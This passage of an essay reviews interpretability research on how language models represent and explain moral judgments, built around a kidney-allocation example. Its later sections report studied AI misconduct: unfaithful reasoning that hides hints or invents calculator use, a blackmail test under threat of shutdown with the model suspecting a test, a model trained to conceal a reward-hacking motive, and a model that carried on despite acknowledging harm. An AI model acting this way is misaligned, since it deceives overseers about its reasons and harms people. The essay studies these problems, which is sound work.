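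The directions also did not line up as the theory predicts. The theory groups fairness with care, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness was closer to authority. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14. Yu and colleagues say the separate directions support theories on which morality has several irreducible parts, but caution that the geometry does not directly test a theory of human morality. That caution seems right, since posts about fairness may resemble posts about authority because both are often about bosses and rules.

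Next, they used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into smaller pieces. At each layer they examined, they took the ten features most closely aligned with the care direction, collected web passages that activated each one, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common. In one Llama model, care divided into features for physical suffering and emotional distress, among others. Authority included features for government regulation and for roles in a hierarchy. They found no feature that GPT-5.1 could describe with confidence for loyalty.

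These findings make it credible that a model asked about the kidney represents the patients' suffering. Moral judgments are often about suffering, but representing it does not amount to treating it as a reason against anything. A feature for descriptions of suffering might activate as strongly on a torturer's manual as on a charity appeal.

### Prevalence, ranking, behavior and cause

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* began by recording which individual neurons became unusually active on 54 moral prompts, using Transluce, a platform that gives each neuron an AI-written description. Of these prompts, 23 were dilemmas, policy questions, questions about ethics itself and role-playing scenarios. The other 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one. Some versions changed how the trolley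 was diverted, from a lever to a bribe or a military order, and others changed who the people were.

The study counted a neuron as ethics-labeled if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm" or "duty". It excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense. In every group of prompts, about 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-labeled.

The position of ethics-labeled neurons in the list varied much more. The study ranked neurons by how strongly they were active relative to their own usual extremes. The first ethics-labeled neuron typically came third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. Moral vocabulary in the prompt does not explain this, because a request to rank the five moral foundations is full of such words, yet its first ethics-labeled neuron came 78th. The study conjectures that concrete harm to identifiable people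 moves these neurons up the list, but it reports an exception in which a question about America's role in the world put one in second place.

The ranking also depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. It was among the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. Without its label, the typical first position in the trolley prompts drops from third to sixth or seventh. Perhaps this neuron mainly responds to trolley problems, which are very common in writing about ethics.

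The study distinguishes four things that an audit of a model's moral judgments might measure. Applied to the kidney case, they come out as follows:

| Target | Question about the kidney model | Result for the study's own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What share of the active neurons have descriptions about ethics? | About 5% |
| Ranking | How near the top of the list are they? | Third in trolley prompts, ninth in others |
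| Behavior | Whom does the model recommend, and how firmly? | In 31 trolley responses, 19 recommended diverting the trolley, 1 advised against it and 11 made no clear recommendation |
| Causal contribution | Would the recommendation change if these neurons did? | Not measured |

Measuring causal contribution requires intervening, such as by switching the neurons off or replacing their activations, and then checking whether the verdict changes. The study only recorded neuron activity. It could not match that activity to verdicts case by case, because it collected the neuron lists and the written responses in separate runs of the same prompts. A neuron's score could also come from the model's answer instead of the prompt, so an ethics-labeled neuron might rank high because the model had begun to write about ethics.

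Prevalence and ranking are poor substitutes for the missing measurement. A 5% share of neurons about ethics does not mean that ethics plays a small part, because neurons about medicine, law or numbers might carry the facts a good decision depends on. A top-ranked neuron may also have no effect on the answer.

The study suggests a standard it calls mechanistic alignment. A model meets it for a class of moral problems if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its conclusions, and still do when only the surface wording changes. Those features don't need labels that mention ethics. The standard is sensible, but someone has to specify beforehand which information is ethically relevant. People who disagree about the kidney may disagree about exactly that, for instance about whether age should count at all.

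### What happens when researchers intervene

Yu and colleagues did intervene, adding each direction to a model's activations while it filled in a moral questionnaire, rating each item from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of a model and a concern, the ratings for that concern rose or fell almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering along the ten closest sparse features worked better than using the original direction in 17 of the 20 combinations where they tried it. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed at moderate strengths, so for the most part the steering did not simply break the models.

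The figure of 68 is somewhat inflated, because for each combination the researchers looked for a layer where the response was positive and nearly linear. More importantly, the steering changed questionnaire ratings, but a model could rate compassion higher and still recommend the same patient.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed models' judgments about particular cases. They studied the Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether Bill killed them intentionally. Half of the 80 scenarios had a harmful side effect and half a beneficial one. The numbers below are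 the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who judged some of the same scenarios showed a gap of 3.15. For the last column, the researchers ran the base model on a scenario and saved its activations at one layer. They then ran the fine-tuned model on the same scenario, replacing its activations at that layer with the saved ones. They repeated this for each layer.

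Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias sits in a few middle-to-late layers and that their method removes it surgically. I think this overstates the result. Activations at a layer depend on every earlier layer, so the swap discards everything the fine-tuned model had computed up to that point. The asymmetry evidently needs some of that earlier processing, which could be spread over many layers. The swap also seems to have undone much of the rest of the fine-tuning, because other test scores moved back toward the base model's. Mistral fell from 56% to 46% on a test of truthfulness, most of the way back to the base model's 43%, and rose from 53% to 59% on a general knowledge test, matching the base model's score.

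The behavioral half of the study is more informative about reasons. Suppose the fine-tuned model justified its high rating on the grounds that Bill knew what would happen. Agents in the beneficial scenarios also know what will happen, so the difference must be explained by something else, and the badness of the outcome can explain it. Whether that badness *should* affect a judgment about intention is disputed. Knobe argued that moral considerations are part of the ordinary notion of acting intentionally. If he is right, the swap removed part of the model's grasp of that notion and not just a bias.

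*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) examines how models' written reasoning changes from step to step. Three models worked through 1,200 moral scenarios in four prescribed steps. Another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian duty and virtue ethics. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of transitions between consecutive steps, and it stayed the same throughout in fewer than a fifth of the reasoning trajectories.

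The changes in leading theory are less chaotic than they sound, because the leader often had only about 35 points and a small shift could put another theory in front. If the leader were drawn at random from five theories, it would change 80% of the time. Mixing theories may also improve accuracy. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4% when the prompt restricted the models to a single theory.

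Huang and colleagues then trained probes to predict the division of points from a model's activations. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in a Llama model and at layer 17 of 81 in a Qwen model. But the researchers estimated that steering would reduce the switching most at layers 6 and 1, respectively. The estimate is rough because they applied the probe to altered activations without running the rest of the model. Still, it suggests that the layer where a probe works best may be a poor guide to where steering will work best.

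They also steered both models as the models wrote, at the layers where the probes were most accurate. Before steering, trajectories that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate in both models. Steering widened this advantage in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points and turned Llama's advantage of 1.3 points into a deficit of 0.2. These changes are small and may have arisen because the steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones. The probes predict which theories the model's prose invokes, and that prose may not describe how the model decided.

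*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports the intervention closest to the kidney case. Sauter and Schirmer made small changes to 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, some vividly described the suffering it would relieve, and some replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

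A survey of 132 people found shifts similar in size to the models'. Relationships moved people most (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3), while benefits had the largest effect on most models. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not always shift in similar ways. One model agreed with the survey on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts matched people's unusually well.

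Sauter and Schirmer looked for these sensitivities inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each pair of dilemmas, they subtracted the activations for the original from those for the variant, and then took a weighted average:

*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ (*h*(variantᵢ) − *h*(originalᵢ)) / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is how much the variant raised the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if it did not. On 32 dilemmas that they had kept aside, adding *s* amplified the model's response to the context and subtracting it muted the response. At the strongest setting, subtraction more than canceled the shift.

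This is impressive control, but *s* may partly represent the answer the model was about to give, as well as a consideration. The activations come from the last token before the model answers, and the pairs in which the answer changed most get the most weight. One could test this by adding the direction for family ties to dilemmas that involve no relationships. If that increased the model's willingness to break rules by the same amount, the direction would be affecting the verdict directly.

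### From moving a verdict to explaining it

Steering shows that the later parts of a network respond to a direction, but not that the direction affected the verdict before steering. Suppose the kidney model's output favors Patient A by a margin of 3, and each unit of activation along a care direction adds 0.5 to that margin. Subtracting eight units lowers the margin by 4, so the verdict switches to Patient B. But if the hospital's message had moved the activations only 0.2 units along that direction, care contributed 0.1 to the original margin of 3, or about 3%, and the rest came from something else.

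To measure how much the care direction contributes in ordinary cases, researchers need activation values that occur in those cases. They could get one through an interchange intervention, taking the activation along the care direction from a version of the message in which the two patients suffer equally and inserting it into the original run. If the recommendation changes, the difference in suffering affected it. If it doesn't, the researchers should hesitate to rule suffering out, because Patient A's suffering and her life expectancy might each have been enough to produce the recommendation.

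They also need controls for general disruption. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation* mentions one such experiment, in which Liga and Yu steered a Llama model's normative stance and used neutral prompts to check how specific the effect was.

A direction can decide the case without corresponding to a reason that the model weighed, just as Davidson's climber did not loosen his grip for a reason. For example, the model might favor one patient because the message describes that patient's pain more vividly.

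If the model weighs suffering as a reason, the effect of suffering on its decision should depend on who is suffering and whether the kidney would help. Researchers could transfer the suffering to Patient B, or add that it comes from a back injury that a transplant wouldn't help. If the vivid description still made the model favor Patient A, the model would be reacting to the description alone. Sauter and Schirmer's emotional variants describe suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, and the useful comparison would be with equally vivid suffering that breaking the rule would not relieve. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the shifts they measured could be responses to longer or more dramatic text.

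### Wrong, or what people call wrong

A feature that passes all these tests is active when a model considers wrongful acts, and it determines the model's verdicts in ordinary cases for what look like the right reasons. It could still represent either that an act *is* wrong or that people call it wrong.

The philosopher R. M. Hare drew this distinction for speech in *The Language of Morals* (1952). For Hare, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something accepts an instruction to herself to do it. But he noted that people also use moral words as if in inverted commas, to report the standards of others. An anthropologist who doesn't endorse a custom can still correctly say that a guest "ought" to refuse the first cup of tea, meaning only that the hosts expect it.

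To continue a sermon and a pirate's diary equally well, a base language model has to track what each writer would condemn, but it doesn't need a moral view of its own. Yu and colleagues found directions for all five moral concerns in base models. It seems natural to read these directions in Hare's "inverted commas" sense, as representing what people call right or wrong without endorsing their judgments.

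The Knobe effect was slight in the base models and clear in the fine-tuned ones. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that predicting text teaches a model which statements occur together, while fine-tuning rewards consistent evaluations that suit human preferences. Fine-tuning might therefore move a model from reporting moral judgments to making them, but it could equally teach the model whose judgments to report. The difference may also arise because base models are bad at following instructions. The ones tested gave middling ratings to good and bad side effects alike.

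Philosophers argue about a human version of the problem, the amoralist, who seems to know which acts are wrong but doesn't care. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation to act on it, at least in a rational person. They conclude that the amoralist uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. Externalists such as David Brink think the amoralist means what everyone else means by the word but isn't motivated by the judgment.

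Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a reliable way of applying color words. Some people will say she has mastered color concepts, and others will say mastery requires being able to see colors. Her reliability can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept it. Similarly, if a feature inside a model sorts wrongful acts from innocent ones with perfect accuracy, that accuracy doesn't settle whether the model has mastered moral concepts.

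Internalists therefore hold that we cannot tell whether a feature is a moral concept without looking at how it influences what the model does, while externalists hold that a model could have the concept and be indifferent to it. The hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute, but it should care about the indifference, because a kidney model that correctly represented an allocation as unjust and still recommended it would be no more useful than one that had no concept of justice. During the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it might be causing real harm and carried on anyway.

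Google DeepMind's roadmap for evaluating moral competence, which Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, raises the related worry that a model might only imitate moral reasoning. It might produce arguments from its training text without the considerations in them guiding its answer. A hospital would want to exclude both this failing and the one Hare described, since either can occur without the other. The anthropologist may reason carefully about what her hosts would condemn, and someone who sincerely condemns an act may only be repeating a sermon.

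The roadmap also stresses that moral decisions depend on many factors at once, some of them not moral, and Sauter and Schirmer designed their variants in response. Varying several factors together is a good way to detect a model that only imitates its training text. That text contains many arguments about saving the young, but far fewer about a case combining a young patient who will probably refuse the medication, an older one who donated a kidney years ago, and a surgeon who is available only on Tuesday.

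### What evidence would separate them

Researchers can start with cases that vary people's opinion of an act independently of its moral features. They could describe a town where everyone approves of denying organs to foreigners, another where everyone condemns it, and two more where people approve or condemn something harmless, such as whistling indoors. An internal feature that tracks local opinion should change with the town's approval, while one that tracks harm or unfairness should change only with the act. A person who uses "wrong" in her own voice can represent both, because she can think that the townspeople approve of something and that it is wrong anyway. Finding two separate internal states in a model, with its own recommendations depending on the one that tracks harm or unfairness, would suggest that it uses the word in the same way.

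That result would not be conclusive, because the model might be reproducing the opinion of the people who wrote its training text or rated its answers instead of the town's. Testing it on new kinds of case would help. For example, if a new technique let two patients share a kidney on alternate weeks, nobody would yet have written an opinion about who should have it in a particular week. If the model's verdict and the feature respond to the patients' need and consent, but not to their names or the order in which they are listed, the model is at least not repeating a verdict from its training text.

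The model might still be predicting what people *would* say, but predicting such verdicts is hard to distinguish from moral judgment, even in humans. Some philosophers think that to be wrong is simply to be something that suitably informed and impartial people would condemn. On this view, an excellent predictor of what such people would condemn differs little from a competent moral judge, except perhaps in whether it cares.

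A more practical test is to argue with a model after it has reached a verdict, as Huang and colleagues did with two models. Appeals to authority made the models report a changed judgment in 95% of cases where their reasoning had kept to one ethical theory, and in every case where it had moved between theories. Arguments about consequences did so in 40% and 80% of those cases, respectively. The samples were small, and judgments that were only modified counted as changed. Even so, models that give way to authority almost every time seem to be reporting opinions more than judging. People also defer to authority, and sometimes they should, so a fair test would compare how models respond to an expert's opinion about transplant survival and to a celebrity's opinion about who deserves to live.

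Conduct is the best test of whether a judgment has the practical role that Hare described. Without asking the kidney model a moral question, researchers could have it manage a transplant list and come across a chance to finish sooner by filling in a missing consent form itself. Suppose the wrongness feature becomes active and the model stops, but it goes ahead when researchers set the feature to its value in an innocent case. The feature would then restrain what the model does as well as what it says. The researchers should also run a version in which editing the form breaks an office rule but the patient has plainly consented. A model that only avoids breaking rules would stop in both versions. Because a model may behave well when it represents the situation as a test, they would also have to check its activations for that representation.

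## A model's stated reasons compared with its internal activity

Asking a model for its reason is much easier than intervening on its activations, but the reason it gives can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for part of the network out of features that people can name more easily, mapped which features influenced which, and tested such maps by suppressing features in the real model. Haiku used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found only the last digit, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

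When the researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. These steps show that the answer is 95, but they do not describe what the network did. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. Haiku learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced right answers, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. The kidney model could likewise have learned to choose between patients in one way and to justify such choices in another.

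Faithfulness is how closely an explanation of a decision matches the process that produced the decision. Haiku produced its explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it can still misdescribe the rest of the process.

Lindsey and colleagues found cases where Haiku's stated reasoning matched its internal activity and cases where it did not. When Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64, it took the square root of 64, as it wrote. When it had to work out the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers saw no sign of any calculation. In another version, the problem was to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Haiku then worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers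 changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. The researchers' methods give a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, so they may have missed some calculation in the calculator case. The backwards reasoning is better established, because suppressing the features for 4 and for division by 5 made Haiku less likely to write 0.8.

### Whether models mention a hint

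Researchers can seldom trace a chain of thought in such detail. An easier method is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model's stated reasons include it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer when the cue was present. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought included a statement that the cue had changed the answer, and a mention of the cue alone did not count.

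Three of the models were reasoning models, which developers train by trial and reward to work through problems at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of switched answers in which each model acknowledged the cue.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59 | 68 | 47 | 13 |
| A black square beside the answer | 25 | 35 | 17 | 3 |
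| A long argument for the answer | 34 | 47 | 16 | 2 |
| An answer planted in the model's own earlier reply | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The reasoning models mentioned the cues' influence far more often than the other models did, but for most cues they still left it out more than half the time. The true rates may be slightly higher, because models also change 1–5% of their answers for no particular reason, and in those cases there is no cue to report. The last row should worry the hospital most, because a doctor who only expressed doubt might get a different recommendation with a new medical justification that omits the doubt.

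Chua and Evans suspect that part of the problem comes from rewarding models for explanations that people like. When they had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses to the same question, it preferred the ones that hid the cue's influence. This makes sense, because a grader who doesn't know that the cue changed the answer will find a confident false argument clearer than an acknowledgment of the cue. DeepSeek-R1's training, by contrast, mostly rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning.

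Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 models that anyone can download. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. This rate depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. The figures also depend on how researchers classify the cases. In other work, Young found that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

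A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that the models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress the acknowledgment. That may be too strong, since final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, and a keyword shows only that the hint came up. But a hospital that reads only the final sentence about years of life would miss the acknowledgment whether or not the model suppressed it.

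Models can also be unfaithful without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) mentions models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. It finds reasoning models more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. The hospital could test for this by asking, in separate conversations, whether Patient A has the stronger claim and whether Patient B does. If the model says yes both times, citing years of life for Patient A and fairness for Patient B, then neither consideration is determining its answer. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Lindsey's update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team noted, so their chains of thought may leave out more.

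These tests may be too strict about incomplete explanations, because an influence is not always a reason. A judge who is harsher when hungry may still be right that she imposed a long sentence because of the defendant's record, if she never weighed her hunger. A model that omits a cue might similarly be reporting the considerations it did weigh. But in the cases where the answer switched, the model had the same facts without the cue and chose differently, so the considerations it cites were not enough to settle the answer. The judge's explanation would have the same defect if she would have released the defendant had she not been hungry.

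### Tests of introspection

A model could have some access to its own states even if it often fails to use it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study from October 2025, sets four conditions for counting a self-report as introspection:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
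- Internality: this dependence runs inside the network. A model that reads its own earlier words and infers what state it must be in does not qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just blurt out a word that the state makes likely.

Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 fails the first condition. A model's correct statement that it is a neural network may fail the second, because the model could have learned the phrase in training.

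The researchers used steering to test for introspection. They recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations. They told the model that they might inject a thought this way, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect one. The researchers acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

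Another of its experiments used a question closer to a request for a reason. The researchers made the model reply to a sentence with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But when they injected "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a story about why it had thought of bread. So it did consult its earlier activations, which is a kind of real access, but these stories were false because the thought of bread came from the injection.

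*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. About three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify what it is.

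Putting the injected word in the conversation beforehand helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them notice the injection, which also suggests that the two abilities work differently. The results depend heavily on the question. At one setting where Qwen often noticed injections, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes less often to such questions than to the question about injections, so it does seem to detect some injections, but a "yes" from a steered model is weak evidence by itself.

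*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) located part of the mechanism by which models detect injected concepts. Some features respond to these concepts and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept relies on largely separate parts of the model, in later layers. Models trained only to predict text lack this ability to detect injections. One reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, compared across stages of training, the ability appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when it was trained to imitate good answers.

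These findings give limited support to trusting a model's stated reasons. If the kidney model had the same abilities, it might detect that something odd was affecting its processing, but it would be much worse at identifying whether the word "young" was the influence. The experiments also did not test whether a model can identify what determined its choice.

### Turning activations into sentences

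Anthropic's natural language autoencoders take the model's self-report out of the process. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

1. They run the model they want to study on some text and record its activation *h* at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.
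4. The score is the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and lower is better. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to close estimates, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The trained autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variation between activations, whereas always guessing the average activation would explain none of it. The descriptions therefore contain a good deal of information about the activations, but they could score this well without being true or even readable.

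The verbalizer's descriptions are readable largely because of how training starts. Before step 1, the researchers train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries teach the verbalizer to describe activations as thoughts, and later training puts little pressure on it to correct this as long as the estimates are close.

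The verbalizer and reconstructor might also have developed a private code in which words lost their ordinary meaning. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor's estimates got only slightly worse, so it was relying mostly on ordinary meaning.

An experiment about rewards gives the best evidence that a description can identify something the model acts on. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two results. The model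 then gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, the most likely explanation is that it changed what the model took the reward to be. But the model's behavior in this setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic has used the method on a test of whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle. In the test, Claude learns that Kyle is about to have it shut down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But one description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

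The description supports only the first of the several steps needed to conclude that the model refused because it knew it was being watched.

The first claim is that the model represented the scenario as artificial. Nobody can check this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions change when a model's suspicion that it is being tested should change. Signs of suspicion were more common on tests than in ordinary use. They increased when the researchers steered the model toward suspicion and decreased when they steered it away, and rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to reduce them. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about how strongly the model represents a situation as a test.

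It is harder to show that a model believes a scenario is constructed than to show that it represents the idea. A reader of detective novels can recognize that a scene is typical of the genre without believing anything about who wrote it. Similarly, an activation might record that the story about Kyle has the features of an invented one, and the reconstructor might then recover that activation best from the description "this feels like a constructed scenario". The score doesn't distinguish belief from recognition of a genre. That takes evidence about how the model uses the information, such as whether possible harm to Kyle stops affecting its decisions.

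Even if the model believed the scenario was artificial, it may have refused for another reason. If its reply had said that blackmail would wrong Kyle, that could have been its real reason despite the suspicion. Similarly, a cashier who finds a customer's wallet may notice the security camera but hand the wallet in because it isn't hers. We would learn more about her honesty from what she does where there is no camera. The matching experiment for the model would weaken its suspicion, leave the story about Kyle unchanged, and count how often it resorts to blackmail. If it never did, the suspicion was not needed for the refusal. If it often did, its regard for Kyle was not enough to stop it, whatever reason it gave.

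The words "designed to manipulate me" could also describe a scenario that a real person constructed to manipulate a model. Suspecting this would be a sensible reason for caution outside a test, so a model that refused for that reason would not be behaving well just to pass one.

A description without any sign of suspicion is also weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. Across the blackmail test, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing. The researchers examined only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion often showed no sign of it. The 16% and 26% rates on coding tests are the shares of responses in which at least one of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so they do not measure how strongly Claude suspected anything.

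Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the method has two advantages over asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested. When asked, the model can reread the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it had not drawn at the time, and it may also answer dishonestly. The verbalizer sees only one activation and has no reason to answer dishonestly. But it is also a language model, and could infer more than the activation contains. Like Davidson's interpreter, it makes its subject intelligible, and its account may be more coherent than the evidence supports.

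### Hidden motives and invented details

Anthropic also tested whether the tool helps find a motive that researchers had deliberately hidden. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The training text included an invented paper listing 52 such biases, including higher scores for recipes with chocolate. The model put chocolate in its recipes, did many other odd things, and learned to conceal why. An AI auditor investigated the model and succeeded if it found the motive common to these behaviours. Anthropic reports that auditors with the tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, while those without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

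This is a large improvement, although the auditors with the tool still failed more than 80% of the time. Finding a motive also does not show that it produced every act that fits it. Lindsey and colleagues traced individual responses in a model trained in the same way. When they suppressed its features for reward-model biases, the chance that it would add an unrequested verse to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. Those features contributed only weakly when the model added chocolate to recipes, which was mostly a direct habit from training. The hidden motive would therefore have been a natural but largely wrong explanation for the chocolate.

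The tool's descriptions also contain made-up details. While the model was completing a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another description, of a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. False claims were usually related to the subject of the text. Claims that appeared at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes. Additional training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

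A claim about what a model was thinking can't be checked against a source text, as a quotation can. In the kidney case, ten descriptions in a row that mentioned years of life would be good grounds for testing that explanation, but a single one would not. The thought log that Chalmers hopes for would need entries far more reliable than these descriptions.

### How well people know their own reasons

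Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with an account of human self-knowledge, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one of its studies, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the stockings' quality. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

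Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices using general theories about why someone would choose a thing. To support this, they asked outsiders, who had not made the choices, to guess what had influenced the participants in several experiments. The outsiders gave much the same explanations as the participants. If the participants had learned anything special through introspection, their explanations should have been more accurate than the outsiders'.

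The same comparison works for language models. If another model, shown only the kidney case and the recommendation, gives the same explanation as the model that made the recommendation, then the explanation does not show self-knowledge. There is some evidence that models do have self-knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a different model trained on records of that behavior. But a model could predict its behavior correctly and still be wrong about the reasons for it.

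In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which they found more attractive, and then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained why they had preferred the face in front of them. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate moral statements on a questionnaire, then secretly reversed some of the statements. About two thirds of the participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of their original opinion.

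This closely resembles the experiment with "bread", because in both cases someone tampers with the record of a choice, and the subject accepts the altered record and gives a reason for the choice. The tampering goes deeper in the model, though, because it changes the internal state that the model draws on. The people still had intact memories but failed to consult them.

In their studies of moral dumbfounding, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, use contraception and come to no harm. Most people said this was wrong and offered reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child, which the story had ruled out. When the interviewer pointed this out, many gave up the reason but kept the judgment, and said they couldn't explain it. Haidt concluded that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people usually reason afterwards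 to defend them.

That conclusion is disputed. Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many participants did not believe the assurance that no harm would result. The possibility of harm could therefore have been their reason, and the interviewer had not refuted it. People who admit that they can't explain a judgment are also not confabulating. Haiku made no such admission when the researchers asked about its sum.

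K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud while solving a problem can report quite accurately what they are attending to, but are less reliable when asked afterwards to explain themselves. Research has found a similar difference in models, which mention hints much more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers.

### The double-standard charge

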